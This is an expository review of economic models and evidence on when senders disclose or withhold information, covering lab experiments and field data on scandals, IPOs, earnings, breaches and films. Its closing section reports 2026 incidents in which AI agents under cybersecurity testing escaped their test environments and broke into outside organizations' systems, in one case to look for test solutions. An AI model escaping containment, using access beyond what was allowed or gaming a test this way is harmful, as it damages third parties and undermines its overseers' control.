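In Gratton and colleagues' model, the sender can start the scrutiny but cannot stop it. They contrast this with a 2007 model by Brocas and Carrillo, in which a sender who knows no more than the receiver decides when to stop a public flow of information. Being able to stop helps the sender. Suppose a buyer thinks a product is 30% likely to be good and will buy it if that probability reaches 50%. The seller runs public tests, each of which moves his belief a little. If she tested until the truth was clear, he would buy 30% of the time. If she stops as soon as his belief reaches 50%, and otherwise continues until it is close to zero, he buys about 60% of the time, because his final belief must average 30%, and 60% of 50% is 30%. He buys even though he knows what she is doing, because a 50% chance that the product is good is enough for him.

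Zhou (2022) studies a sender who controls a *disclosure window*, the period in which information flows to the decision maker, but not the content of that information. As Kolb and Zhou describe the model, the sender chooses when to open the window and when to close it. She opens it late so that she can first learn in private. For example, a company might test a prototype privately for some months before letting a potential investor watch further tests.

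In Gratton and colleagues' model, the sender knows her type from the outset and delays because she fears scrutiny, whereas Zhou's sender delays to learn more and meanwhile comes to know more than the decision maker. According to UC Davis' *Optimal Disclosure Windows*, a seminar abstract of Zhou's paper, the open window then narrows this gap, and it stays open longer when the gap is larger. An investor therefore has to interpret both when the tests open to him and how long they stay open. Zhou's model predicts a late start followed by a long window for a sender who has learned a lot in private, but in Gratton and colleagues' model a late start always means less scrutiny, because the deadline is fixed.

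### Fakes that take no time to make

The senders so far have received their claims, but in *Make it 'til you fake it*, Boleslavsky and Taylor (2024) consider a sender who has to produce hers by completing a project, which takes an uncertain amount of time. An ethical sender submits only a real project. A strategic sender may also complete a real one, but can produce a fake at any moment for a fee. The receiver wants to approve real projects and reject fakes, and must choose whether to approve a project when it arrives.

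In Boleslavsky and Taylor's model, early submissions are suspicious. The single equilibrium begins with a "phase of doubt", in which strategic senders fake at random times and the receiver approves at random. The receiver benefits only from projects that arrive after this phase.

A simple version shows why. Suppose half of all senders are strategic, each sender, strategic or ethical, completes real projects at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the receiver loses as much by approving a fake as he gains by approving a real project. He is willing to approve at random only if a new submission is 50% likely to be real, so fakes must also arrive at an overall rate of 0.5 a year. As strategic senders submit their fakes and leave, the remaining senders are increasingly likely to be ethical. After 1.39 years, no strategic senders are left, so the receiver can trust every later submission. Before then, he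 breaks even on average.

His approval rate has to rise during the phase of doubt by just enough to compensate strategic senders for waiting, or they would all fake on the first day. If they discount the future at 20% a year and faking reduces their payoff by a tenth of the value of approval, he approves 84% of submissions at the start and 100% by the end.

Boleslavsky and Taylor examine three ways for the receiver to do better:

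- He can commit in advance to a rule. The best one leads strategic senders to fake at one particular date, on which he approves. Everything that arrives earlier is then real, yet he must still reject some of it, because a sender who was sure of early approval would fake early. The delay gives strategic senders time to finish real projects. If the date were 1.39 years away, half of them would have done so.
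- He can delegate the decision to someone more cautious. Suppose this person approves only if a submission is at least 75% likely to be real. Strategic senders then have to fake at a third of the previous rate. The phase of doubt lasts three times as long, but the receiver gains on average from each approval during it.
- He can pay for a test before deciding. The probability that he tests may first rise and then fall over time.

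Early submissions are suspicious here, while late ones are suspicious in Gratton and colleagues' model, because the receiver decides at a different time. In their model he must wait for a fixed deadline, so an early fake has to survive more scrutiny and bad senders hold theirs back. Here he decides as soon as he receives a submission, so coming early brings no extra scrutiny, and a strategic sender saves time by faking. The speed of faking alone doesn't explain the difference, since Gratton and colleagues' result also holds when false claims are available first.

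The arrival of news can itself be faked. In *Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky 2023), a decision maker can postpone a risky choice until news reveals how it would turn out, but he does not know when the news will come. An agent with different interests, who does not know how the choice would turn out either, may be able to fake a report that looks the same as a real one. Since she has no private knowledge for a fake report to reveal, the decision maker has to judge a report by how likely real news was to arrive at that moment.

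## Laboratory experiments with people

Unraveling depends on receivers assuming the worst about silence, and the most pessimistic cheap-talk results depend on senders lying whenever it benefits them. Economists can test both assumptions in a laboratory, where they know what the sender knows and whether her message is true. In these experiments, people are less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes, and some are more honest.

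### Hiding a low number

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) uses a game designed to meet the conditions for unraveling as closely as possible. A computer draws a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. She can report it at no cost or stay silent, but she cannot report a false number. The receiver then guesses the number, in steps of one half. He earns more the closer his guess is to the secret number, and she earns more the higher his guess is. Both know the rules, so a receiver who gets no report knows that the sender saw the number and chose not to report it. In equilibrium, senders report every number above 1, and receivers guess 1 after silence.

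In the 2018 version of their paper, Jin and colleagues describe an experiment at Harvard Business School in which 324 people, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds with anonymous partners who changed at random. One group of 114 kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. A second group of 120 switched roles at random, also without feedback. The remaining 90 switched roles too, but after each round they saw the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own earnings.

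| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

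Senders with high numbers nearly always reported them, but without feedback most senders with a 2 did not. Overall, senders stayed silent 35% of the time. With full unraveling, only those who drew a 1, a fifth of senders, might stay silent. About half of the silent senders had a 1, a third had a 2 and a sixth had a higher number.

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a unit too high after silence. A sender who reported a 2 got a guess of 2, while one who stayed silent got an average guess of about 2.25, and Jin and colleagues calculate that hiding a 2 maximized a sender's expected earnings. Senders seem to have understood this, because when asked at the end what receivers had guessed after silence, those in the two groups without feedback gave average answers of 2.27 and 2.14, close to the true figures. Senders therefore departed from the theory largely because receivers guessed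 too high.

Receivers' answers suggest that they misread silence because they underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. They knew that hardly anyone with a 1 reported it, but without feedback they thought that only about 27% of senders with a 2 did, when the true figure was 42%. They also underestimated how many senders with a 3 reported it. As a result, they thought a silent sender was more likely to have a middling number than she really was. Even people who shrewdly hid low numbers when they played senders were too trusting when they played receivers.

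Carelessness explains some of the error, because the best guess was near the bottom of the scale and random guesses would mostly be too high. Jin and colleagues estimate that about 11% of guesses in the fixed-role group were random, based on receivers' mistakes about numbers that senders had reported. If all the other guesses had been 1.5, which was about the best guess available, the average guess would have been 1.67, but it was 2.24. Most receivers came close to either allowing correctly for senders' choices or treating silence as if all five numbers were still equally likely.

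Generosity toward senders doesn't seem to explain the high guesses either. In additional sessions at New York University, Jin and colleagues asked 26 people to guess a hidden number again when no sender would gain from a high guess. Their guesses rose slightly instead of falling, though the change was not statistically significant. Across all 212 participants in New York, receivers overestimated hidden numbers by 0.45, compared with 0.48 in the matching group at Harvard. With ten possible numbers instead of five, they guessed an average of 3.4 after silence, when the true average was 2.6.

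### What feedback changed

Receivers who saw the truth after every round gradually stopped overestimating silent senders. Their average guess after silence fell from 2.19 in the first 15 rounds to 1.50 in the last 15, when the true average was 1.46. In the fixed-role group without feedback, guesses fell only from 2.33 to 2.18 while the true average fell from 1.81 to 1.59, so the error grew slightly.

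Once receivers respond to silence by guessing 1.5, a sender with a 2 does better by reporting it. Senders in the feedback group did report 2s more often as the rounds went on. Unraveling was still incomplete, since complete unraveling would have brought the average unreported number down to 1.

Receivers may have learned which guess paid without understanding why, since they lowered their guesses after learning that they had guessed too high. Even in the feedback group, they thought at the end that only 32% of senders had reported a 2, when 50% had. Jin and colleagues also showed the two groups with changing roles how often senders in their session had reported each number, but guesses after silence did not fall over the next five rounds.

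This matters because receivers outside a laboratory rarely get such prompt correction. Someone who buys a house every ten years has few chances to learn what silent sellers were hiding. A restaurant customer may eat out every week and never find out how clean the kitchens were.

### Choosing which evidence to show

In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the sender had a single, conclusive piece of evidence. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, gave senders several weaker pieces of evidence and limited how many they could show. The 414 participants, undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University, each played 30 rounds in a fixed role.

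In each round, an urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball in it carries a letter:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender sees the urn's color and the letters on some balls drawn from it. She can show the receiver at most one ball in some treatments and at most three in others. He then states how likely he thinks the urn is to be red. She earns more the higher his answer, while he does best by stating his honest belief. The treatments also differ in how many balls she can choose from, which both players know. After each round, everyone sees the urn's color and all the balls the sender had.

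If she shows her best balls, the same evidence means very different things depending on how many she had to choose from. The table gives the probability that the urn is red after the best possible message.

| What she shows | No choice of balls | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A | 82% | 60% | 50% |
| Three As | 99% | 93% | 53% |

With 50 balls to choose from, nearly every sender has an A to show, so the receiver learns almost nothing from seeing one. Three As from ten balls are still strong evidence, because ten balls from a yellow urn include that many only 7% of the time.

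When senders had no extra balls to choose from, they often hid bad ones and showed only about two thirds of the number allowed. When they had 10 or 50 to choose from, they picked the good ones and showed at least 95% of the number allowed. Farina and colleagues analyzed the last 15 rounds, in which 56% of senders followed the theory's prediction at least four times out of five.

Farina and colleagues measured informativeness as the correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's answer. This correlation is zero if the receiver learns nothing and one if he always learns the color. They also calculated how much could have been learned from the same messages by an ideal receiver who knew how senders behaved on average.

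| Balls shown | Balls available | Theory | Ideal receiver | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Senders' messages contained much more information than predicted when they had 50 balls to choose from. Farina and colleagues trace this to a minority of *deception averse* senders, as they call them, who showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. They made up 17% of senders in the treatment with three balls out of 50 and 9% in the treatment with three out of ten. In the three-out-of-ten treatment, they earned 32 points a round, compared with 60 for the senders who behaved as predicted.

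Receivers became more cautious when senders had more choice, but not cautious enough. Their average answer after a single A fell from 82% when the sender had one ball to 64% when she had 50. The 82% was correct, but the 64% was well above the theoretical 50% in the earlier table. Deception-averse senders made the correct answer slightly higher than 50%.

Receivers were about equally overoptimistic when a sender hid her evidence and when she selected it. Their answers were 10 to 15 percentage points too high when she had no choice of balls and showed none, and 5 to 12 points too high when she showed the full number from a larger pool. But selection misled receivers more overall, because they saw selected evidence in almost every round of those treatments, whereas it was much less common for senders without a choice to show nothing.

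A rule forcing senders to show the full number of balls would not stop them from selecting which ones to show. The rule might not help much even when there is nothing to select, because deception-averse senders sometimes hide an A that would mislead. In a simulation of the treatment with a single ball, compulsory disclosure left informativeness unchanged at 0.32, and informativeness rose only to 0.34 if receivers also interpreted the ball correctly on average.

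Other experiments have had mixed results on whether competition between senders protects receivers. In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) had buyers bid for goods after sellers showed them evidence, often selectively. Buyers bid skeptically, but not skeptically enough. Sellers disclosed more when they competed, but buyers also became more naive, which cancelled the benefit to them. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to make buyers less careful. Sheth (2021), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, also found that competition increased disclosure, but in that experiment it left receivers better off.

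Receivers may also miss what a partial disclosure implies about the undisclosed information. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders disclosed more bad news when they had two attributes to report instead of one. They did so because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anyone who reported only one of the two, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

### Talk that anyone could fake

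Jin and colleagues borrowed much of their design from earlier cheap-talk experiments, including the secret numbers and the messages that begin "The number I received is". Their main change was to prevent senders from lying. In the original experiment, reported in Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006), the sender could claim any number.

Cai and Wang found that senders passed on less information the further their interests diverged from those of receivers, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. But messages were consistently more informative, and receivers relied on them more, than in the model's most informative equilibrium. Cai and Wang called this *overcommunication*. Average earnings were still close to the prediction.

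If some senders are honest, a receiver should give messages some weight, so relying on them more than the theory predicts can be reasonable. But Farina and colleagues report that receivers in cheap-talk experiments typically trust messages too much.

Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, draw on a 2020 survey by Blume and colleagues to summarize 25 years of experiments. The experiments generally confirm that people pass on less information when interests diverge, but offer little or no evidence that people use the vague ranges the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon also question whether results from experiments that restrict people to a few numerical messages apply to ordinary conversation.

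*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) repeated a five-number version of the game in Taiwan and again found overcommunication. The same people came closer to equilibrium in a simpler three-number version, which suggests that part of the overcommunication comes from the game's difficulty.

That fits one of the two main explanations, that people reason only a few steps ahead. In theory, senders exaggerate more as receivers discount their claims more, until receivers learn nothing from exact figures. If people stop after a step or two, the messages still reflect the truth.

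The other explanation is that some people dislike lying. The experiment by Farina and colleagues supports a version of this, although its senders could not lie. The deception-averse senders gave up money, mainly when their best evidence would have misled the receiver. A sender who had merely failed to think ahead would have had no obvious reason to treat the two urns differently. The experiment does not show how much each explanation contributes when senders are free to lie.

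People are also not always more helpful than they need to be. *Can there be a Market for Cheap-Talk Information?* describes an experiment in which subjects gave poor information even when this did not increase their earnings, and the market for that information collapsed.

### Why the two kinds of experiment err in opposite directions

Senders in these experiments communicate less than theory predicts when their evidence can be checked, and more than it predicts when they use cheap talk. Farina and colleagues point out that this is partly because people can only fall short of a prediction of full disclosure, while any honesty counts as overcommunication when messages are predicted to be worthless. In their own game, where theory predicts an outcome between these extremes, senders both hid evidence and showed unexpected candor.

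A receiver can still learn a lot when senders don't disclose everything. Given how senders behaved in the game by Jin and colleagues, a receiver who interpreted silence correctly could have eliminated about 83% of his initial variance. Theory predicts that cheap talk conveys no information when interests are this opposed, so it would have to be far more informative than predicted to do as well.

In both settings, receivers take what they see too much at face value. Farina and colleagues can explain receivers' errors in their data by assuming that some receivers treat the balls they are shown as a random sample and infer nothing from missing ones. Such receivers make withholding profitable. They should make lying profitable too, but some senders have moral qualms about lying, which limits the damage.

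People seem more willing to stay silent than to lie. Without feedback, nearly six in ten senders with a 2 hid it, knowing roughly how much receivers would overestimate them. If this holds more widely, silence is a worse sign than most receivers think, and an unsupported claim is a better sign than the standard theory predicts, though perhaps not as good as receivers believe.

### Few experiments on timing

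Few experiments seem to let senders choose when to disclose. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Farina and colleagues, the sender makes one decision per round and the receiver responds immediately, so neither tests whether people hold back information before public news or delay false accusations until the last minute.

The results suggest that delays could be longer than the models predict, because a sender loses less by waiting if receivers are slow to suspect her silence. Receivers might also pay too little attention to dates. Suppose that voters in the model by Gratton and colleagues find every new accusation equally credible, whenever it appears, and think less of a party that makes none. Parties with false accusations would then all wait until the deadline to avoid scrutiny, while those with true ones would still speak at once. The date would be more informative than in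 equilibrium, but the voters would not notice. An experiment could test this by letting senders choose when to make a claim and asking receivers how likely each claim is to be true.

### Students playing for small sums

Participants in Jin and colleagues' main sessions earned about 27 dollars on average, and a receiver in the fixed-role group could earn at most 44 cents per round. To test whether higher stakes helped, Jin and colleagues had 57 of these receivers guess one more hidden number for ten times as much. The receivers fell 9.3% short of the best achievable expected payoff, compared with 10.5% before, and the difference was not statistically significant. The senders' shortfall dropped from 5.5% to 3.4%. Higher stakes may therefore help the side that already plays better. But a receiver could still win at most 4.40 dollars, so the result is little evidence of how an investor with millions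 at risk would behave.

It is even less clear how high stakes would affect honesty. In the treatment with three balls out of ten, deception-averse senders gave up about 34 cents a round. Some of them might behave differently if they could lose a job by telling the truth. Companies also make disclosure decisions through managers and lawyers, and it is unclear whether one person's reluctance to deceive would still affect the outcome.

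Professional receivers might do better than students. A credit analyst who regularly learns how silent borrowers turned out gets feedback similar to the feedback that corrected the receivers' guesses. Both experiments matched strangers at random, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a sender has a reputation to lose.

Silence is also unusually easy to notice in the laboratory, because receivers in these games know exactly what the sender could have shown them. A shopper may never think about a test result that is missing from a label, so people could be more naive in real markets. However, Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, found that buyers who did not know how much evidence a seller had adjusted quite well and, if anything, became more skeptical.

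## Field data on the timing of disclosure

Researchers who study disclosures outside the laboratory can usually see when the news came out, but not when the sender learned it. A company that reports a loss in November may have hidden it since March or discovered it in October. Researchers therefore look, with varying success, for patterns that late discovery would not produce.

### Scandals before presidential elections

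Gratton and colleagues tested their prediction that false accusations come out later than true ones on scandals involving US presidents. They used Nyhan's record of the weeks between 1977 and 2008 in which the Washington Post first mentioned a new scandal about the sitting president. They kept only the first terms of presidents who then ran for re-election, which left 15 scandals under five presidents, from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush.

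They sorted the scandals by searching newspapers up to 2016, court decisions and scholarly books. They classed a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed wrongdoing or other damaging conduct by the president, his close family or his political associates. They classed it as fake if someone won a libel case over it or all the politicians involved cleared their names. One scandal, "Iraq-gate", fitted neither category, and they counted it as real. They left out another because it did not involve Carter's own administration. They report that reversing either choice does not change the overall pattern.

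In UNSW's *Vital Signs*, Holden gives two examples of fake scandals: the October 1980 claims that Jimmy Carter's brother Billy was a Libyan agent of influence, and the 1996 claims that Bill Clinton's White House had improperly acquired FBI files on political opponents.

Most of the fake scandals came out in the last three months before an election, while the real ones were scattered across the whole term. Gratton and colleagues ran two tests on this pattern. In the first, they calculated how likely such a difference would be if real and fake scandals had the same timing. In the second, they calculated how likely the data would be if the ratio of fake to real scandals rose steadily as the election approached, as predicted. The results support the prediction if the first probability, or p-value, is low and the second is high. The table also includes their data on share offerings, described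 below.

| Data | Cases | p-value if timing is the same | p-value if the predicted order holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandals, whole term | 15 | 0.114 | 0.834 |
| Scandals, last 60 weeks | 10 | 0.003 | 0.839 |
| Share offerings, judged after 3 years | 529 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Share offerings, judged after 5 years | 403 | below 0.001 | 0.361 |

Over the whole term, the difference in timing is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Because there are so few scandals, the tests could easily miss a real difference, and the high values in the last column only weakly support the predicted order.

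The result for the last 60 weeks looks much stronger, but its exact value is not very reliable. For any given number of fakes, there are at most 252 ways to choose which of the ten scandals are fake. Even if every fake had come out after every real scandal, randomly assigned labels would produce that pattern with a probability of at least 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. The reported 0.3% is lower, so it probably relies on approximations that work better in larger samples.

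Comparing real with fake scandals helps rule out the rival explanation that sources simply release scandals when voters are paying most attention. If they did, real scandals would bunch before elections too.

Late discovery is harder to rule out, because nobody recorded when the sources got their material. The real scandals came out at scattered dates, which suggests that journalists do not generally discover more just before an election. But people may invent accusations mainly in the last months of a campaign, when demand for them is highest. The fakes would then come out late even if nobody held them back.

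### How long firms let investors look

The second dataset covers initial public offerings by US firms between 1983 and 2016. Investors can study a firm's prospectus from the announcement of the offering until trading begins. Gratton and colleagues predict that firms with poor prospects will choose a shorter period. They counted a firm as good if its shares outperformed the market over the following three or five years, and as bad otherwise.

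This measure can distinguish good firms from bad ones even if investors understood the gap and allowed for it in the first-day price. The average return should be the same for short and long gaps, but the share of firms that beat the market should differ. Suppose a good firm is worth 100 and a bad one 50. If 80% of firms with long gaps are good, their shares start at 90. The good firms then gain 11% and the bad ones lose 44%. If only 40% of firms with short gaps are good, their shares start at 70, and fewer firms gain, but those that do gain 43%. The average return is zero in both cases. Gratton and colleagues therefore compare the gaps of good and bad firms instead of testing whether long gaps predict higher returns.

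Good and bad firms clearly chose different gaps, and bad firms tended to choose shorter ones. But the data fail the second test when performance is judged after three years. That test requires the ratio of good to bad firms to rise with every increase in the gap. Suppose 20% of good firms choose a short gap, 30% a medium one and 50% a long one, compared with 40%, 20% and 40% of bad firms. Good firms allow more time overall, but the ratio of these shares rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and then falls to 1.25.

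After five years, the data are consistent with the strict order. Gratton and colleagues think this is because a firm's private information emerges slowly once the intense scrutiny of the offering ends. That is plausible, but the five-year sample is also smaller, so any prediction is harder to reject.

Just as late discovery could explain late disclosure, an urgent need for money could explain quick share sales. Weak firms may run short of cash more often and have to sell quickly, even if they have no wish to avoid scrutiny. Gratton and colleagues accept that they cannot use their data to distinguish this from a strategic choice. Market booms might also produce the pattern, if firms rush to sell shares while prices are high and those shares later do badly.

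### Bad news in clusters

Tse and Tucker (2010), in *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings*, studied when firms warn investors that earnings will disappoint. They suspected that managers prefer to warn soon after their competitors do, because investors will then blame the industry instead of the manager. They tested this with duration analysis, which estimates how likely a firm is to warn at each moment if it has not yet done so. They found that firms speed up their warnings after others in the industry have warned.

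Warnings may cluster without herding, either because firms in an industry learn of their shortfalls at the same time or because a manager learns from a competitor's warning that her own sales are about to fall. Tse and Tucker tested both explanations and concluded that most of the clustering was due to herding. But they could not see when each manager learned of her own shortfall, so their conclusion depends on how well their tests account for what managers in an industry learn together.

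Even if managers time their warnings, their motive is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, which Acharya and colleagues cite to support their model, also found that firms speed up warnings when market conditions are poor. This finding and the lack of clusters of good news fit the model, but they also fit Tse and Tucker's explanation, since a manager with good news has no blame to share. Stock prices might help distinguish the two explanations. In the model, disclosure after bad public news raises the stock price, whereas a manager who wants to share blame might issue a warning even if the price falls.

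China has a better baseline for measuring delay, because firms there schedule their annual report dates in advance. Cao and Wang (2021), in *Waiting and following*, used these schedules to find that firms wait for others in their industry and then follow them. A planned date shows when a firm expected to be ready, but the firm may postpone its report because its accounts really are unfinished.

Investors in other firms can also learn less from an earnings announcement when it is delayed. According to UIC Business' *Timing Matters in Earnings Announcements*, a delayed announcement moves the share prices of other firms in the industry 24% less, and some of the relevant information leaks out during the delay.

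#### Late warnings and lawsuits

Shareholders often sue firms after bad news, which gives managers a reason to disclose it early. Research described in IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011) found that, among firms that expected to miss analysts' forecasts, those that said so in the last few weeks of a quarter were 45 times more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit than those that said so in the first few weeks.

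This difference is large, but it does not measure how much a particular firm would gain by disclosing sooner. Dain Donelson, one of the researchers, acknowledges that they could not observe when a company got its bad news. Firms that warn early may also have milder problems, or managers who are more careful in other ways. The finding fits Marinovic and Varas's model, in which the threat of litigation can prompt firms to disclose bad news, but it does not show that the late firms were concealing anything.

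### Choosing an hour when few people are watching

Managers can also try to soften bad news, without hiding it for long, by releasing it when investors and journalists are busy. Listed US companies report earnings every quarter, so a manager choosing between a quiet morning and a busy evening usually has the results already. Late discovery is therefore a smaller problem for studies of this timing.

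deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, looked at when firms report disappointing earnings. As Simmons (2014), in *Ed deHaan*, describes the research, it covered more than 120,000 quarterly announcements from 2000 to 2011. Earlier researchers had often inferred attention from how fast share prices moved. deHaan and colleagues measured it more directly, by counting news articles, downloads of company filings and Google searches, and by timing how long analysts took to update their forecasts.

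People paid less attention to earnings announced after trading hours or on days when many firms reported, and those earnings were worse relative to forecasts. Firms also gave less advance notice of bad results. Firms with good results seemed to move their announcements to days when more people were watching.

Fridays were an exception, because managers released more bad news then even though attention was no lower. deHaan and colleagues also found that a firm's share price fell when it merely scheduled an announcement for a Friday, which suggests that investors took the choice of day as a bad sign. In March 2012, the daily deals company Groupon chose a Friday evening to report that its loss was larger than it had first announced. Its shares fell 9% within an hour.

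deHaan told Simmons that moving an announcement has little downside, so managers may choose a Friday even if they doubt that it will fool investors. But the fall in the share price when a firm schedules a Friday date suggests that the move can hurt the firm. Some managers may not know that Friday timing doesn't fool investors.

Firms often change their announcement dates for harmless reasons, which makes strategic changes harder to identify. Uninformed sellers in Dye's model similarly make it harder to identify sellers who are withholding bad news. deHaan accepts that nobody can know what a firm intended in any single case. Bad results may also take longer to prepare, for example because accountants have to revalue assets, so a firm could give shorter notice or announce later in the day without intending to hide them.

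Managers who release results in the evening may also want to give investors time to read the report properly. In October 2012, a printing firm mistakenly filed Google's disappointing results during the trading day. Google lost 22 billion dollars in market value within minutes, before trading stopped. A fund manager later said that the results were not really that bad.

#### When everyone chooses the same hour

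By 2011, only 2% of earnings announcements came during trading hours, down from 22% in 2000. An announcement outside those hours is therefore almost no evidence of bad news. If an investor initially puts the chance of bad news at 50%, learning that the firm will report outside trading hours can raise it to 51% at most.

In a note in the University of Florida's *Publications*, Tucker describes a 2024 study with Wang on firms that announce earnings at a different time of day than they recently have. They examined whether this change is a warning sign of later misreporting in the firm's accounts. Tucker writes that the study challenges the conventional view that managers hide bad news outside normal trading hours. That challenge raises doubts about deHaan and colleagues' result for evening announcements, but not about their result for busy days.

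### Data breaches on busy news days

Companies have more freedom over when to announce a data breach than when to report quarterly earnings. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, studied breaches that US companies announced between 2008 and 2018. They used the Wall Street Journal to measure *news pressure*, their term for how busy each day was for business news.

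Comparing busy and quiet news days could mislead, because a large breach is itself news and might make a day busy. Foerderer and Schuetz therefore used only the part of news pressure that companies could have predicted. This also helps with the problem of late discovery, since there is no obvious reason a company would discover a breach just before a predictably busy day. The method still requires that nothing else connects predictably busy days with the timing of disclosure, such as a season when business news is usually heavy and investigators also tend to finish their work.

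In one study, companies announced 4.44% more breaches when predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher. The effect was stronger for breaches that were severe, had causes inside the company, or exposed health records or login details. Companies probably have the most to gain when these kinds of breaches are overlooked.

The effect on share prices was much larger. The median company lost $347 million in market value after announcing a breach on a day with average news pressure, but $85 million when news pressure was one standard deviation higher. Milder breaches are unlikely to explain the smaller loss, because companies were more likely to time severe ones strategically. But the comparison does not show how much of the reduction was permanent and how much of the loss was only delayed until investors had time to read the announcement.

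Companies announce only 4.44% more breaches on a day when news pressure is one standard deviation above average, which is surprising if a well-chosen day can save the median company about 262 million dollars. Many companies may be unable to wait, or may not realise how much the day matters. A single announcement on a busy day is also weak evidence that the company chose the day strategically, because only about 4% of the announcements on such a day are in excess of the usual number.

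Foerderer recommends giving companies as little leeway as possible over when they announce a breach. In a summary from his university, TUM (2022), he argues that longer deadlines let companies time announcements strategically and defeat the purpose of disclosure. A short deadline would also make delay easier to interpret, if regulators can establish when the company discovered the breach.

Political opponents, by contrast, want people to notice their accusations. Nyhan found fewer new presidential scandals when other stories filled the news. This may be because media organisations save scandals for quieter weeks, but Gratton and colleagues point out that journalists also have less time to investigate the president when there is a lot of other news. Late discovery could therefore again explain a pattern that looks like deliberate timing.

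### Films that critics do not see in advance

Film studios usually show a new film to critics before its release, but sometimes they withhold it, a practice known as a *cold opening*. The studio has a finished film it could show, so having nothing to show cannot explain its silence. If audiences assumed the worst about withheld films, as unraveling requires, studios would gain nothing by withholding any film except the worst.

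Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films. Films with a cold opening, meaning they were not shown to critics before release, earned 10% to 30% more at the US box office than comparable films that critics had seen, and fans tended to be disappointed by them. The same researchers note in a companion paper that films without advance reviews tend to be below average in quality. These findings suggest that some people buy tickets because they do not realise that missing reviews are a sign of low quality.

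Selection is a concern here, though late discovery is not. Studios choose which films to withhold, and they may choose those that would have sold well despite bad reviews, such as films with a loyal following. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such choices may account for some of the difference.

An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, covering 856 films, found that withheld films earned 15% more at the US box office, but found no such increase in foreign markets or DVD sales. Reviews and audience opinions are already available when a DVD goes on sale, and probably also when many films open abroad. If withheld films simply had more popular appeal than their quality suggests, their foreign and DVD sales should have been higher too.

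The box-office figures do not show what moviegoers were thinking. Some may notice that a film has no reviews but fail to draw the right conclusion, while others may never look for reviews or may not notice that they are missing. These mistakes need different remedies, because a label saying "not shown to critics" would help people who had not noticed the missing reviews but might do little for those who had.

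Studios also stay silent much less often than the students in Jin and colleagues' experiment did, withholding only 7% of the 856 films. In an earlier draft, Brown and colleagues attribute this to studios overestimating how shrewd audiences are, and estimate that moviegoers reason only one or two steps ahead, about as far as people do in laboratory games. But studios may have other reasons to show their films to critics, such as staying on good terms with those whose praise they will want for later films. They may also expect good reviews for most of their films, in which case withholding them would reduce ticket sales.

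## When AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers admitted that models they were testing or training had broken into other organizations' computer systems. For several of these incidents, the public record shows when the developer found out, a date missing from most field data. Outsiders can therefore ask whether a developer that disclosed an incident late had been waiting or had only just learned of it.

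### Who spoke first

The best-documented case began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the models were running as *agents*, which can use software tools and act without step-by-step instructions. They escaped from a sealed test environment and found login details that other people had left exposed on the internet. From July 11 to 13, they used these details to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to the test.

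Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The agents were OpenAI's, but the public did not yet know this and, by its own account, neither did OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer worried about its data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these while responding to the attack. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

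Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed nine days later with *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests that Anthropic ran with an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

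Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests with Irregular, but journalists reported both before the companies did. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported the Meta incident on the news site The Information, citing unnamed people. Meta confirmed it on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

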